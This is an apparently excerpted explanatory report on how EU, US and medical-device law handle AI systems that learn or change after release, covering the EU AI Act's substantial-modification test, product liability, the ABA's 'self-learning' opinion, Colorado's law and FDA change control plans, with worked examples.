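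The evidence for copying is strongest for the EU AI Act. Neither the European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 nor the European Parliament's position of June 2023 mentioned adaptiveness in its definition of AI. Adaptiveness was in the text that came out of the final negotiations, which ended in December 2023, a month after the OECD adopted its revised definition. Recital 12 of the Act calls for a definition closely aligned with the work of international organizations, and the OECD gave alignment with the EU and Japan as a reason for updating its definition when it did.

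Recital 12 also explains adaptiveness more narrowly than the OECD does, as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". If the Act required this, most chatbots would fall outside a law that its drafters plainly wanted to apply to them, but the definition says only that a system "may" be adaptive. In guidelines of February 2025, the Commission confirmed that the ability to learn after deployment is "not a decisive condition" for counting as AI. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but it is hard to see how a court could read "may" as "must". Drafters who believed that all AI learns from use would have had little reason to write "may".

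The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. These rules were already in the 2021 proposal, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission said then that it wanted a "future proof" definition of AI. The rules are therefore much more likely to come from planning for future systems than from confusion about chatbots.

The EU's new **Product Liability Directive** lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, and it covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. The Commission proposed it in September 2022, again before ChatGPT's release, with a clause about products that "continue to learn after deployment". Under the previous directive, from 1985, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale.

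Under the recitals of the new directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm the product causes. If a heating controller learns from a family's habits and, after a year, starts to let a bedroom get dangerously hot, the maker can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the controller was safe when sold. The clause addresses a gap in the old law, and nothing in its history suggests that anyone thought chatbots were such products.

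The reference to learning also does little harm if someone applies it to the wrong product. Learning is one item on a list of circumstances, so a court that examines a locked model can find that it cannot learn and go on to the next item. Even if a court thought a chatbot had taught itself when its manufacturer had in fact released a new version, the result would often be the same, because manufacturers are also liable for defects in software updates under their control. The distinction matters even less in the final text, which adds "or acquire new features", because a product can acquire features without learning.

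The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 is different because it bases a duty on the term "self-learning." The ABA's ethics committee reasoned that the output of many "self-learning" tools could lead directly or indirectly to the disclosure of client information, and concluded that lawyers must obtain the client's informed consent before entering such information into these tools. Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* points out that the ABA's formal opinions are persuasive but not binding, and that state bars and courts may take a different view.

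The committee published no drafting record, so the evidence has to come from the opinion's wording and from earlier opinions. In January 2024, six months before the ABA, the Florida Bar used the term "self-learning" in an ethics opinion and described such programs as adding users' inputs to their existing parameters, or weights. Read literally, this description expresses the mistaken belief that the models learn from every use. The term then reached practicing lawyers in much the same sense. 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* says self-learning tools "learn from themselves as they process more data" and gives ChatGPT as the example.

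More charitably, the ABA committee may have used "self-learning" loosely to mean a tool whose provider trains later models on what users enter, in which case its concern is legitimate. But the committee was writing about the risk that one user's information would appear in another user's answers, and it did not distinguish between immediate learning, later training and stored records. The most likely explanation seems to be a mixture of mistaken belief and borrowed wording.

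### A lawyer's letter and the wrong reason for caution

Suppose a lawyer pastes a letter into a consumer chatbot and asks for a more polite version, and the letter includes the lowest settlement the client would accept. The model's weights do not change when it rewrites the letter, so the other side's lawyer can't get the figure by asking the same chatbot that afternoon.

The settlement figure can still reach other people. The provider may keep the conversation, its employees may review it, and a court may order the company to hand it over. Only 25% of people in DuckDuckGo's survey knew that law enforcement or a court could subpoena AI chats. If the provider trains on conversations, the letter may also end up in a later model's training data. Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, though Lin notes that these are mostly boilerplate or famous texts. A figure that appears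 once in an obscure letter is unlikely to be reproduced, but a client might reasonably object to even a small chance.

The ABA committee also worried that a tool could reveal one client's information to lawyers in the same firm who work for another client, even if no other firm used the tool. Some firms maintain an ethical wall, an internal barrier that keeps certain lawyers away from certain files. A shared memory or a document search could carry the settlement figure across that wall without changing the model's weights. The danger is therefore real, and the duty to ask the client is sound, even though the model learns nothing during the chat.

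Requiring consent for the wrong reason can still do harm. A lawyer who thinks consent is needed only for "self-learning" AI will ask a software vendor whether its model learns from what users type. The vendor can truthfully answer no and still keep all of that text for years. Correcting the lawyer's belief about AI would then make things worse, because the lawyer would see no need for consent.

Mistaken beliefs about learning also undermine client consent, which is informed only if the lawyer describes the risk correctly. A client who is told that the AI will learn a secret and repeat it to strangers may refuse a tool that deletes everything after use, but accept one that stores everything because it "does not learn".

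In the same opinion, the ABA committee gave better advice when it told lawyers to read a tool's terms of use and privacy policy to find out who will have access to the information. That advice works whether or not the model ever learns. The American Psychological Association similarly warns in its publishing policy that the organization running an AI tool "will likely have access" to what people enter. Lin criticizes this wording for lumping together logs, databases and training. It could be more precise, but unlike the term "self-learning", it gives authors a true reason to be careful.

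The term may yet become accurate for some legal software. The legal-AI company Harvey was an early customer of the retraining startup Trajectory, though that does not mean Harvey trains on confidential letters. If a legal tool did train on a client's letter, its provider could no longer remove the client's information just by deleting the stored conversation, because training would already have changed the model's weights. The provider would have to go back to a version of the model saved before that training, or retrain the model without the letter. A client deciding whether to consent would need to know whether the provider could do either.

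## When does a change to a high-risk AI system require a new assessment?

Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk AI system requires a new assessment if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. The test does not depend on whether the model learned anything, so a company can update a model's weights every week without a new assessment if it planned the updates properly. Even a customer's change to one setting may require a new assessment if nobody planned for it.

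The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring as high-risk. A system that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk whether its weights stay fixed or change every night.

A 2026 amendment postponed these rules to December 2027 for applicant ranking and most other listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies preparing their first assessments already have to decide how much future change to include, with little official guidance.

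### The first assessment and its baseline

The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

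The result becomes the baseline for judging later changes. Point 2(f) of Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to include, where relevant, a detailed description of pre-determined changes to the system and its performance, and of the technical means that will keep it compliant. A provider whose system will learn from use therefore has to describe that learning before the first customer uses the system.

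The provider of an applicant-ranking system sets the baseline itself, decides which future changes it covers, and later judges whether a change falls outside it. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, employment systems are assessed through "internal control", which does not involve a notified body (an independent organization authorized to check products). Some biometric systems need a notified body, and AI in a regulated product follows that product's own procedure. National authorities can inspect the provider's documents and disagree, but usually only after the system is in use.

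### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that meets two conditions. First, it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". Second, it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or modifies the purpose that the provider assessed. As a formula,

substantial modification = unforeseen AND (affects compliance OR alters purpose).

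An unforeseen change that does neither is not substantial, nor is a foreseen change, even one with a large effect. Whether a change counts as substantial therefore depends heavily on what "foreseen" means.

The wording on compliance is also imprecise. The definition covers a change if compliance "is affected", while the text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page covers one that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals explain a law's articles but do not override them. A cautious provider would still test any change that might affect compliance before concluding that it did not.

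A substantial modification makes the system legally new, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment even if the system stays with its current user. The new assessment can be much smaller than the first. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on product rules, which says that companies need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper, but the paper's author, Daniel Schnurr, is solely responsible for its conclusions.

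A customer can also make a substantial modification. An employer that does so becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment. The original provider normally has to help with information and technical access. However, CERRE notes that the Act does not seem to require the employer to tell the original provider about the change, so the original provider may not know about it.

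### The exemption for systems that continue to learn

Article 43(4) contains an exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the documentation under Annex IV, point 2(f). Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed them. A statement in the manual that "the system may improve over time" would not be enough.

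The recital describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Weekly retraining by an automatic pipeline fits this description well. A versioned update that engineers train and release once a year fits it poorly, because the system does not adapt between releases. The yearly update can still avoid a new assessment under the general definition if the provider foresaw or planned it. The exemption for learning uses the stricter word "pre-determined" and requires specific documentation.

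Two other duties apply to a learning system even when its changes are exempt. Article 15(4) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loops. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether the system still complies. Where relevant, this monitoring must cover interactions with other AI systems.

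These provisions can be arranged as a procedure:

1. **Is the system high-risk?** If not, there is no conformity assessment to renew. A company that gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose, such as filtering applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to carry out a first assessment.
2. **Did the first assessment cover the change?** If the system changes by learning, the provider must have determined, assessed and documented the change in advance. For other changes, the provider must have foreseen or planned them. If the change is covered and its results stay within the assessed limits, the existing assessment remains valid.
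3. **If the change is not covered, does it alter the system's purpose?** If so, the system needs a new assessment.
4. **If the purpose is the same, does the change affect compliance?** If so, the system needs a new assessment. If not, the provider records the change and updates the documentation where necessary.
5. **Does monitoring still show compliance?** Monitoring continues in every case. If it shows that the system has left the assessed limits, the provider can no longer treat the change as covered.

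According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a system's evolution has no legal implications in principle, but providers of high-risk systems should anticipate it in their risk management, and a substantial modification may require a new assessment.

### Four changes to a system that ranks job applicants

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyzes video recordings. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, because they alter the system's purpose, data and functions.

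Smaller changes are harder to judge. CERRE asks what happens if the retailer starts to use the system for every vacancy, from warehouse staff to managers, but changes nothing else. The system still ranks external applicants, but the provider tested it on a narrower group of jobs. CERRE wants the Commission to explain how far a system's purpose can expand within one listed use before the change counts as substantial.

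The four changes in the table are also borderline, and three closely follow CERRE's variants. No court or authority has yet ruled on such a case, so the likely results come from applying the procedure above.

| Change | Do the model's weights change? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining on similar data | Yes | No new assessment if the provider planned it and the results stay within limits |
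| Weekly retraining on recruiters' choices | Yes | Exempt only if the provider assessed the learning process and controls its feedback loop |
| A new underlying general-purpose model | Yes, through replacement | New assessment likely unless the first one covered replacements and how to test them |
| An adjusted cut-off score | No | No new assessment within a range that the provider tested; uncertain outside it |

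#### Yearly retraining

In CERRE's version, the employer's HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The data are the same kind as before, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. A provider can easily plan for this by specifying the data, the training method and the tests that each new version must pass.

Suppose the documentation requires that women's chance of reaching the shortlist be at least 90% of men's. After one retraining, the system shortlists 30% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 93%, so the update is within the limit. After another retraining a year later, the figures are 30% and 26%, a ratio of 87%. The provider planned the retraining but not this result, so it cannot release that version under the plan. It could train another version, keep the old one, or carry out a new assessment if the system would still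 meet the Act's requirements.

#### Weekly retraining on recruiters' choices

Weekly retraining creates a feedback loop because the system's rankings influence the recruiters' choices that it is later trained on. Suppose 100 people apply, 50 from each of two equally qualified groups, and the system slightly favors the first group. Recruiters read only the top 20 applications, 12 from the first group and 8 from the second. They invite half of these applicants from each group, 6 from the first and 4 from the second.

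If the training program counts everyone else as rejected, it records a success rate of 12% for the first group (6 of 50) and 8% for the second (4 of 50). The model can then learn to rate people in the first group as one and a half times as likely to be good candidates, although the recruiters treated the two groups identically. The next ranking may favor the first group even more.

Article 15(4) is meant to address this kind of problem. The provider could train only on applications that recruiters had actually read, which would give a success rate of 50% for both groups. It could also move a random selection of lower-ranked applicants near the top, so that recruiters see people they would otherwise miss. Neither remedy is complete, because recruiters may have their own biases, which the model can also learn.

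CERRE says that performance changes from online learning, such as from users' interactions, may fall outside the rules on substantial modification if the provider anticipated and assessed them. The changes must still stay within the limits of the risk assessment. Weekly retraining is close to what this exemption was written for, if the provider assessed the process and its safeguards in advance.

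The provider may also want to try each week's weights on a small share of applicants before releasing them to everyone, much as Cursor compares versions of its coding model. CERRE finds it unclear whether such a trial counts as research on a new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research before release but excludes "testing in real world conditions" from that exemption. It allows such testing of high-risk systems under separate rules, which require a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved, among other safeguards. These would be hard to arrange every week, so a provider planning such trials has good reason to include them in the first assessment.

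#### A new underlying model

Many companies build their products on a general-purpose model from another developer. In CERRE's example, the vendor replaces the model behind the ranking system with a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. The exemption for continued learning fits this case poorly because the system has not learned from its own use. The vendor would have to show that it foresaw or planned the replacement.

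The vendor could have written that it would adopt new versions of the model if they passed a fixed set of tests. But it could not have measured the performance of a model that did not exist yet, and the new model may fail in ways that the old tests do not detect. The change will probably require a new assessment unless the first one covered replacements in some detail.

The vendor also needs to know when the model changes, because a supplier can change it without changing the product name. Article 25(4) requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. The agreement could require the supplier to notify the vendor of every new version and keep the old one available while the vendor runs its tests. The general-purpose model comes under separate EU rules.

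#### An adjusted cut-off score

An employer can change who gets an interview without changing the model. Suppose that at a cut-off score of 70, 20% of younger applicants and 10% of older applicants reach the shortlist. The HR department lowers the cut-off to 60, and the shares rise to 40% and 30%. Older applicants were half as likely as younger ones to be shortlisted, and are now three quarters as likely. This shift is larger than either yearly retraining produced, and returning the cut-off to 70 would reverse it.

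If an employer changes a setting that the vendor provided, and stays within the range the vendor tested, the change was foreseen. If the employer goes outside that range and the change affects compliance, the employer may become the provider of a modified system. Someone who asked only whether the AI had learned from use would miss this change.

### An approved update can degrade another system

CERRE's hospital example shows that even a well-planned update to one AI system can cause problems in others. Four AI systems from different vendors work together in surgical care, and each has passed its own assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk before the operation. System B suggests anaesthetic doses, using more conservative settings for high-risk patients. System C monitors patients on the ward for deterioration and sets its alarms according to System A's risk class. System D uses System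 C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update is covered by a change plan similar to those the FDA authorizes for medical devices. On its own, the update probably isn't a substantial modification.

Suppose System A classes patients as high-risk when their predicted chance of dying within 30 days is at least 5%. The old version gave an 80-year-old patient a 6% chance, and the new one gives a more accurate 4%. The patient is no longer classed as high-risk, so System C loosens its alarm settings and may react later if the patient's condition worsens. System C's vendor had tested it with the old classes, under which patients like this one got tighter settings. The more accurate prediction from System A has made System C less safe, even though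 System C itself hasn't changed.

The definition of substantial modification refers to a change to "an AI system", but here the problem comes from how several systems work together. The duty in Article 72 to analyze interactions with other systems could help, but each vendor may know little about the other three products, and the hospital, which knows how they fit together, did not design any of them. CERRE identifies the division of responsibility as an open question. As a precaution, System A's vendor could tell the hospital about every recalibration, and the hospital could have the other vendors check their products with the new scores before it accepts the update.

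### Is unpredictable drift "foreseen"?

Suppose the vendor of the applicant ranker has documented how it trains the system each week, what data it uses, and the limits it sets on accuracy and on differences between groups. After a year, the system is within every limit, but it now ranks applicants higher if the gaps between their jobs are short, which nobody predicted. It is unclear whether the Act would treat this as a change the vendor foresaw.

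Article 43(4) exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider has "pre-determined" them, and Annex IV asks for a detailed description of those changes. On a strict reading, the exemption probably does not cover what a model learns after release if the provider could not have said in advance what that would be. But the exemption would then apply to almost nothing, because a provider that could list everything a model was going to learn could usually put that knowledge into the model before release. Recital 128 also refers to systems "automatically adapting", which suggests that the drafters did not expect providers to know every step in advance.

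Under CERRE's more permissive reading, the provider has to anticipate and assess the learning, and the changes have to stay within the limits of the risk assessment, but their exact path does not matter. The preference for short gaps would be covered as long as the system continued to meet every requirement.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, add a condition about evidence. They write about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and distinguish three cases:

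- **Anticipated adaptation** includes choosing tools from a documented list, using the context within a session and retrieving documents. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested, documented and assessed it.
- **Continuous learning** changes the weights with data from deployment. If the provider did not foresee and test it in the first assessment, any resulting change in behavior is a candidate for a new assessment.
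- **Emergent drift** includes new ways of combining tools that nobody anticipated and a stored memory that gradually changes what the agent does. This is the hardest case, because the provider may be unable to tell whether the agent is still within the limits of its assessment.

The third case can arise even in a system whose weights never change. For example, an agent that stores notes about past hiring decisions might begin to follow them as a policy.

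Nannini and colleagues argue that providers should therefore save versions of an agent's whole operating state, including its tools, memory and policies. Providers should also compare the agent's behavior with the original assessment, automatically detect drift beyond set thresholds, and have a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. Without such records, a provider cannot distinguish a real change from ordinary randomness in a model's answers.

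They conclude from this that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act. "Currently" is too strong, because the requirements for listed high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027. But the argument is persuasive, because a provider cannot justifiably claim that its system has stayed within the assessed limits if it has no way to tell.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, approaches the question philosophically, asking when a changed object is still the same object. On this account, an AI system remains the same if it keeps its function, the commitments that define its proper working (its "trustworthiness profile"), and the degree to which it meets them (its "trustworthiness level"). The criterion does not depend on how the system changed between two moments, which makes it closer to CERRE's reading than to the strict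 one.

Ferrario's example shows why stable accuracy is not enough. A hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. During a respiratory disease outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds new fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. Hospital engineers make further changes without the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy remains stable, but the explanations become useless to doctors who have to talk to patients' families. The provider insists that it is the same system, and many clinicians disagree. The new constraints and explanations changed the system's commitments, so by Ferrario's criterion it is a different system unless the provider determined the changes in advance and the system's trustworthiness level did not fall.

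The criterion is hard to apply. It requires the same trustworthiness level at both moments, but any real measurement varies a little, and a single overall level can stay the same when a gain in accuracy offsets a loss of fairness. Ferrario offers the criterion as an aid to thinking about audits and does not claim to have validated a compliance procedure.

Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act for deciding when two stand-alone systems count as the same, which is a further problem for systems that learn separately at each customer. The triage provider has sold licenses to twelve institutions. If each copy learned from local patients, an incident at one hospital might not be relevant to the other eleven. The same would be true of an applicant ranker that learned each employer's preferences.

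The reading based on limits seems the most workable of these, but only if the provider measures the right things. A preference for short gaps between jobs can disadvantage people who have been ill or have cared for children. A limit on the difference in outcomes between men and women might detect part of this effect. But if nobody measures outcomes for people with disabilities, the system could stay within every written limit and still discriminate against them. It would be odd to call that harm "foreseen" just because the provider foresaw the retraining.

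The limits also have to cover total change from the original baseline. If a vendor allows each weekly update to reduce the ratio between two groups' shortlisting rates by half a percentage point, the ratio can fall by 26 points in a year without any update exceeding the limit. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but says the benefit has to be weighed against the extra burden.

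Part of the difficulty comes from older product law. The Blue Guide's test for software depends on whether an update changed the product's functions or performance in an unanticipated way, whether it altered or increased the hazard, and whether someone made the modified product available. Nannini and colleagues point out that this test suits separate updates but not a product that changes continuously while it stays with the same customer. Article 43(4) removes part of the problem by requiring a new assessment even when nobody distributes the system again, but someone must still identify when gradual change became substantial.

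### The incentive to plan for everything

Foreseen changes need no new assessment, so providers have a reason to describe as many possible changes as they can in the first one. CERRE describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice because it determines who will have to do further assessments later. If a vendor covers only one model and one kind of job, the vendor or its customers will have to reassess often. A vendor may hope to avoid reassessment entirely by using broad wording, such as "retraining on relevant employment data, with any suitable model".

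Broad drafting is sometimes legitimate. An employer benefits if the vendor has tested a wide range of cut-off scores, and a vendor that must repeat its paperwork after every improvement may leave a known flaw in place. CERRE makes a similar argument against an expansive definition of substantial modification. The companies that supported its work would benefit from a narrower definition, but the argument is reasonable, particularly for security fixes and bias corrections.

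The best safeguard against vague plans is to require evidence for everything they cover. A provider that wants freedom to retrain on any employment data should have tested the system with a similarly wide range of data, including cases in which retraining goes wrong. Recital 128 supports this by requiring the provider to assess the changes as well as describe them. But the provider of an applicant ranker assesses its own system, so an outsider may not examine an overly broad plan until something has gone wrong.

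### Where the law stands in December 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its recitals give late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures as reasons for the changes. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, it took effect on July 27 and moved the start of the main high-risk rules as follows:

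| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as applicant ranking and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Omnibus did not change the definition of substantial modification. The Omnibus amended Article 43, but the Commission's online copy still has the earlier text, with a warning. CERRE's paper, written after negotiators had agreed on the Omnibus, treats the exemption for continued learning as still available.

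For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where other EU product law gives equal or better protection. The requirements it can limit include those of Article 15, so the duty to control feedback loops might eventually differ between a medical device and a system that ranks job applicants.

What counts as a significant change matters even before the first assessment, because older systems get special treatment. According to the Commission's FAQ, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if someone significantly modifies them, with a separate 2030 deadline for those that public authorities use. The FAQ's cut-off for older systems is August 2, 2026, which was the start date under the old timetable. A vendor whose older ranker retrains every week has an interest in calling each update routine, because a significant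 change would bring the whole system under the Act.

There is still no official guidance on these questions. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice, lists planned guidelines on substantial modification and a voluntary template for monitoring after release, but the Commission does not appear to have published a draft of those guidelines. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, help companies decide whether a system is high-risk, not whether a later change requires a new assessment.

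CERRE recommends that the missing guidelines include worked examples of changes that are and are not substantial, as EU guidance on medical software already does. It also suggests sorting changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards or human oversight.

Harmonised standards could supply more of the technical detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that only one of the seven main drafts, on quality management, had completed its public consultation. The others were still confidential working drafts. Nannini and colleagues expect one of these, on logging, transparency and human oversight, to address the boundary between anticipated adaptation and unanticipated change. The standards bodies aimed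 to finish by the end of 2026.

### Colorado's similar exemption

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, Senate Bill 24-205, borrowed this idea. It defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. It exempted changes from continued learning if the organization using the system, or its contractor, had determined them in advance in its first impact assessment and they also appeared in the technical documentation.

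In August 2025, Colorado's legislators failed to agree on a replacement for the law and instead postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. The 2024 wording is therefore useful for comparison but may not match Colorado's current law.

In the EU, the vendor of an applicant-ranking system plans what learning is permitted, while under Colorado's 2024 text the employer would have done so. An employer is better placed to know how its recruiters behave, but it may know little about the vendor's training pipeline.

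Colorado's text also required employers to repeat the impact assessment at least once a year, even without a substantial modification. A ranker that drifted a little every week would have needed a new assessment within a year, even if every update was exempt. The EU Act requires continuous monitoring but sets no date for a new assessment, so a learning system that never crosses a recognized threshold could keep its first assessment indefinitely.

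## How do medical-device regulators approve changes in advance?

The FDA approves changes to a medical device in advance by reviewing a plan for them together with the device. A company that wants to retrain its diagnostic model every year can submit a predetermined change control plan, or PCCP, which describes the retraining, the tests each new version must pass and the risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can release new versions that follow it without seeking approval again. The EU AI Act's exemption for planned changes is similar, except that the vendor of a system that ranks job applicants, for example, assesses its own plan instead of needing a regulator's approval.

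The FDA also accepts plans for devices that update themselves. There is no clear sign that any authorized device updates itself, and only about one in twenty newly authorized AI devices has a plan of any kind.

### From locked algorithms to planned changes

A device reaches the US market by one of three main routes. Under the 510(k) route, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness directly. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

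The maker of a device cleared under 510(k) must normally file a new submission with the FDA if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if its intended use changes in a major way. This rule suits a machine-learning model less well than a pump that engineers redesign every few years, because any retraining that makes a real difference may count as a significant change.

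In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might handle such models. Developers would submit "pre-specifications" describing what would change and an "algorithm change protocol" describing how. According to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, they would be responsible for their systems' performance in real use and keep the FDA informed about it, and a change of intended use would restart the approval process. The paper was only a proposal and included 18 questions for the public.

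Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change needs no new submission if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may attach conditions, such as performance requirements or a duty to notify it or users if the device stops working as intended. The section covers all kinds of devices, as the FDA official Jessica Paulsen pointed out in a 2024 presentation (Paulsen (2024), in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*).

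The FDA set out the details for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), after publishing a draft in April 2023. The guidance is not binding, but it describes what reviewers expect from manufacturers.

The FDA issued the current version of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) in August 2025. According to the trade newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025), the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy. It probably cut references from the 2024 text to President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which supplied the text's definitions of AI and machine learning, and to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

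The procedure seems to have stayed the same. The law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the August version includes the earlier decision flowchart and the rule on comparing new devices with older ones. The plan also has the same three parts, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

### One retraining, from plan to release

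The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists the changes the maker intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

The FDA's 2024 guidance illustrates this with six imaginary devices. One is software that recommends ventilator settings for a healthcare provider to enter. When the FDA authorized the software, its maker had too little data on patients with a particular condition. The maker plans to retrain the model once it has more data, to improve the recommendations for these patients at each hospital.

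The guidance leaves the condition and the numbers blank. For example, the condition could be a severe chronic lung disease, and the target could be to keep variability in two recommended settings, the volume of air per breath and the volume per minute, within 5%.

In the description of modifications, the maker would state this target, the reason for the change, and how often it expects to update the model. It would also state whether a person or the software itself will carry out the update, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Here hospitals may get different versions, so the maker has to explain which local conditions justify a difference.

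The protocol has four elements. The right-hand column fills them in for the ventilator software, with invented details where the guidance gives none.

| Element | What the maker has to settle | Ventilator software |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Where new data come from, who decides the right answers, and how test data stay separate from training data | Records from patients with the disease at several hospitals; three lung specialists agree on the best settings for each test case |
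| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | The weights may change but the model's structure may not; retraining starts after 500 new patients |
| Performance evaluation | Which measures, statistical tests and pass marks apply | Variability within 5%, no rise in adverse events, and no loss of performance for other patients |
| Update procedure | How the new version reaches users, what they learn about it, and how the maker monitors it | Engineers install it only at the relevant hospitals, with a new label and a way to return to the old version |

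The impact assessment then compares the retrained software with the original. Training on patients with lung disease could make the recommendations worse for everyone else, so the evaluation includes other patients. If the plan also allowed the software to work with a new type of ventilator, the maker would have to consider how the two changes affect each other and what they do together.

In the FDA's first scenario, the maker retrains the model as planned, checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, and meets the criteria. It updates the label to explain how the model incorporates local experience, installs the new version at the hospitals concerned, and records the change in its quality system, the company's documented procedures for designing and producing devices. It does not need a new submission.

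A real device, Fibresolve, has gone through much the same process. It helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Its model is locked, and the FDA authorized a change plan along with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under that plan. The retrained version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Before releasing the new version, the maker also had to show that it performed no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

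Fibresolve's plan still used the terms "pre-specifications" and "algorithm change protocol" from the 2019 paper. Paulsen's slides also keep some of the older language, describing the first part of a plan as what the maker "intends the algorithm to become as it learns". Fibresolve learned in a separate retraining, and doctors received a tested release, but a reader could easily take the slides' wording to mean that the device learns on the ward.

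### What counts as a deviation

In the FDA's second ventilator scenario, the maker has to use a different reference standard (what it treats as the right answer when it scores the model) from the one in its protocol. The FDA counts this change as a deviation and requires a new submission, even though the plan listed the retraining.

The source of the settings affects what the test result means. Suppose the three specialists are no longer available, and the maker instead uses the settings that patients' own doctors chose. The new model might match those doctors almost perfectly and pass. But the doctors may have been choosing poor settings for this disease, which could be why the maker wanted specialists. Even with the same pass mark, the test would no longer measure what the FDA agreed to.

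The protocol should say that if a new version misses its test targets, the maker will record the failure and not release the version. Doing so follows the plan, which the maker is never required to use. Releasing the version anyway would be a deviation. The guidance allows another test if the maker traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This is sensible if a file was corrupted, for example, but repeated tests also increase the chance that a bad model passes by luck.

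Unexpected improvements can also fall outside a plan. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a device monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its maker retrains the model under an authorized plan and finds that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the maker must file a new submission before claiming that the device can do this.

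The FDA draws similar lines for its other examples:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside a set margin | A claim to predict instability |
| Skin-lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
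| X-ray software that finds misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detection of collapsed lungs, even if equally accurate |
| Ultrasound assistant for shoulder scans | Better detection of abnormalities | A claim of improved performance in a subgroup of children |

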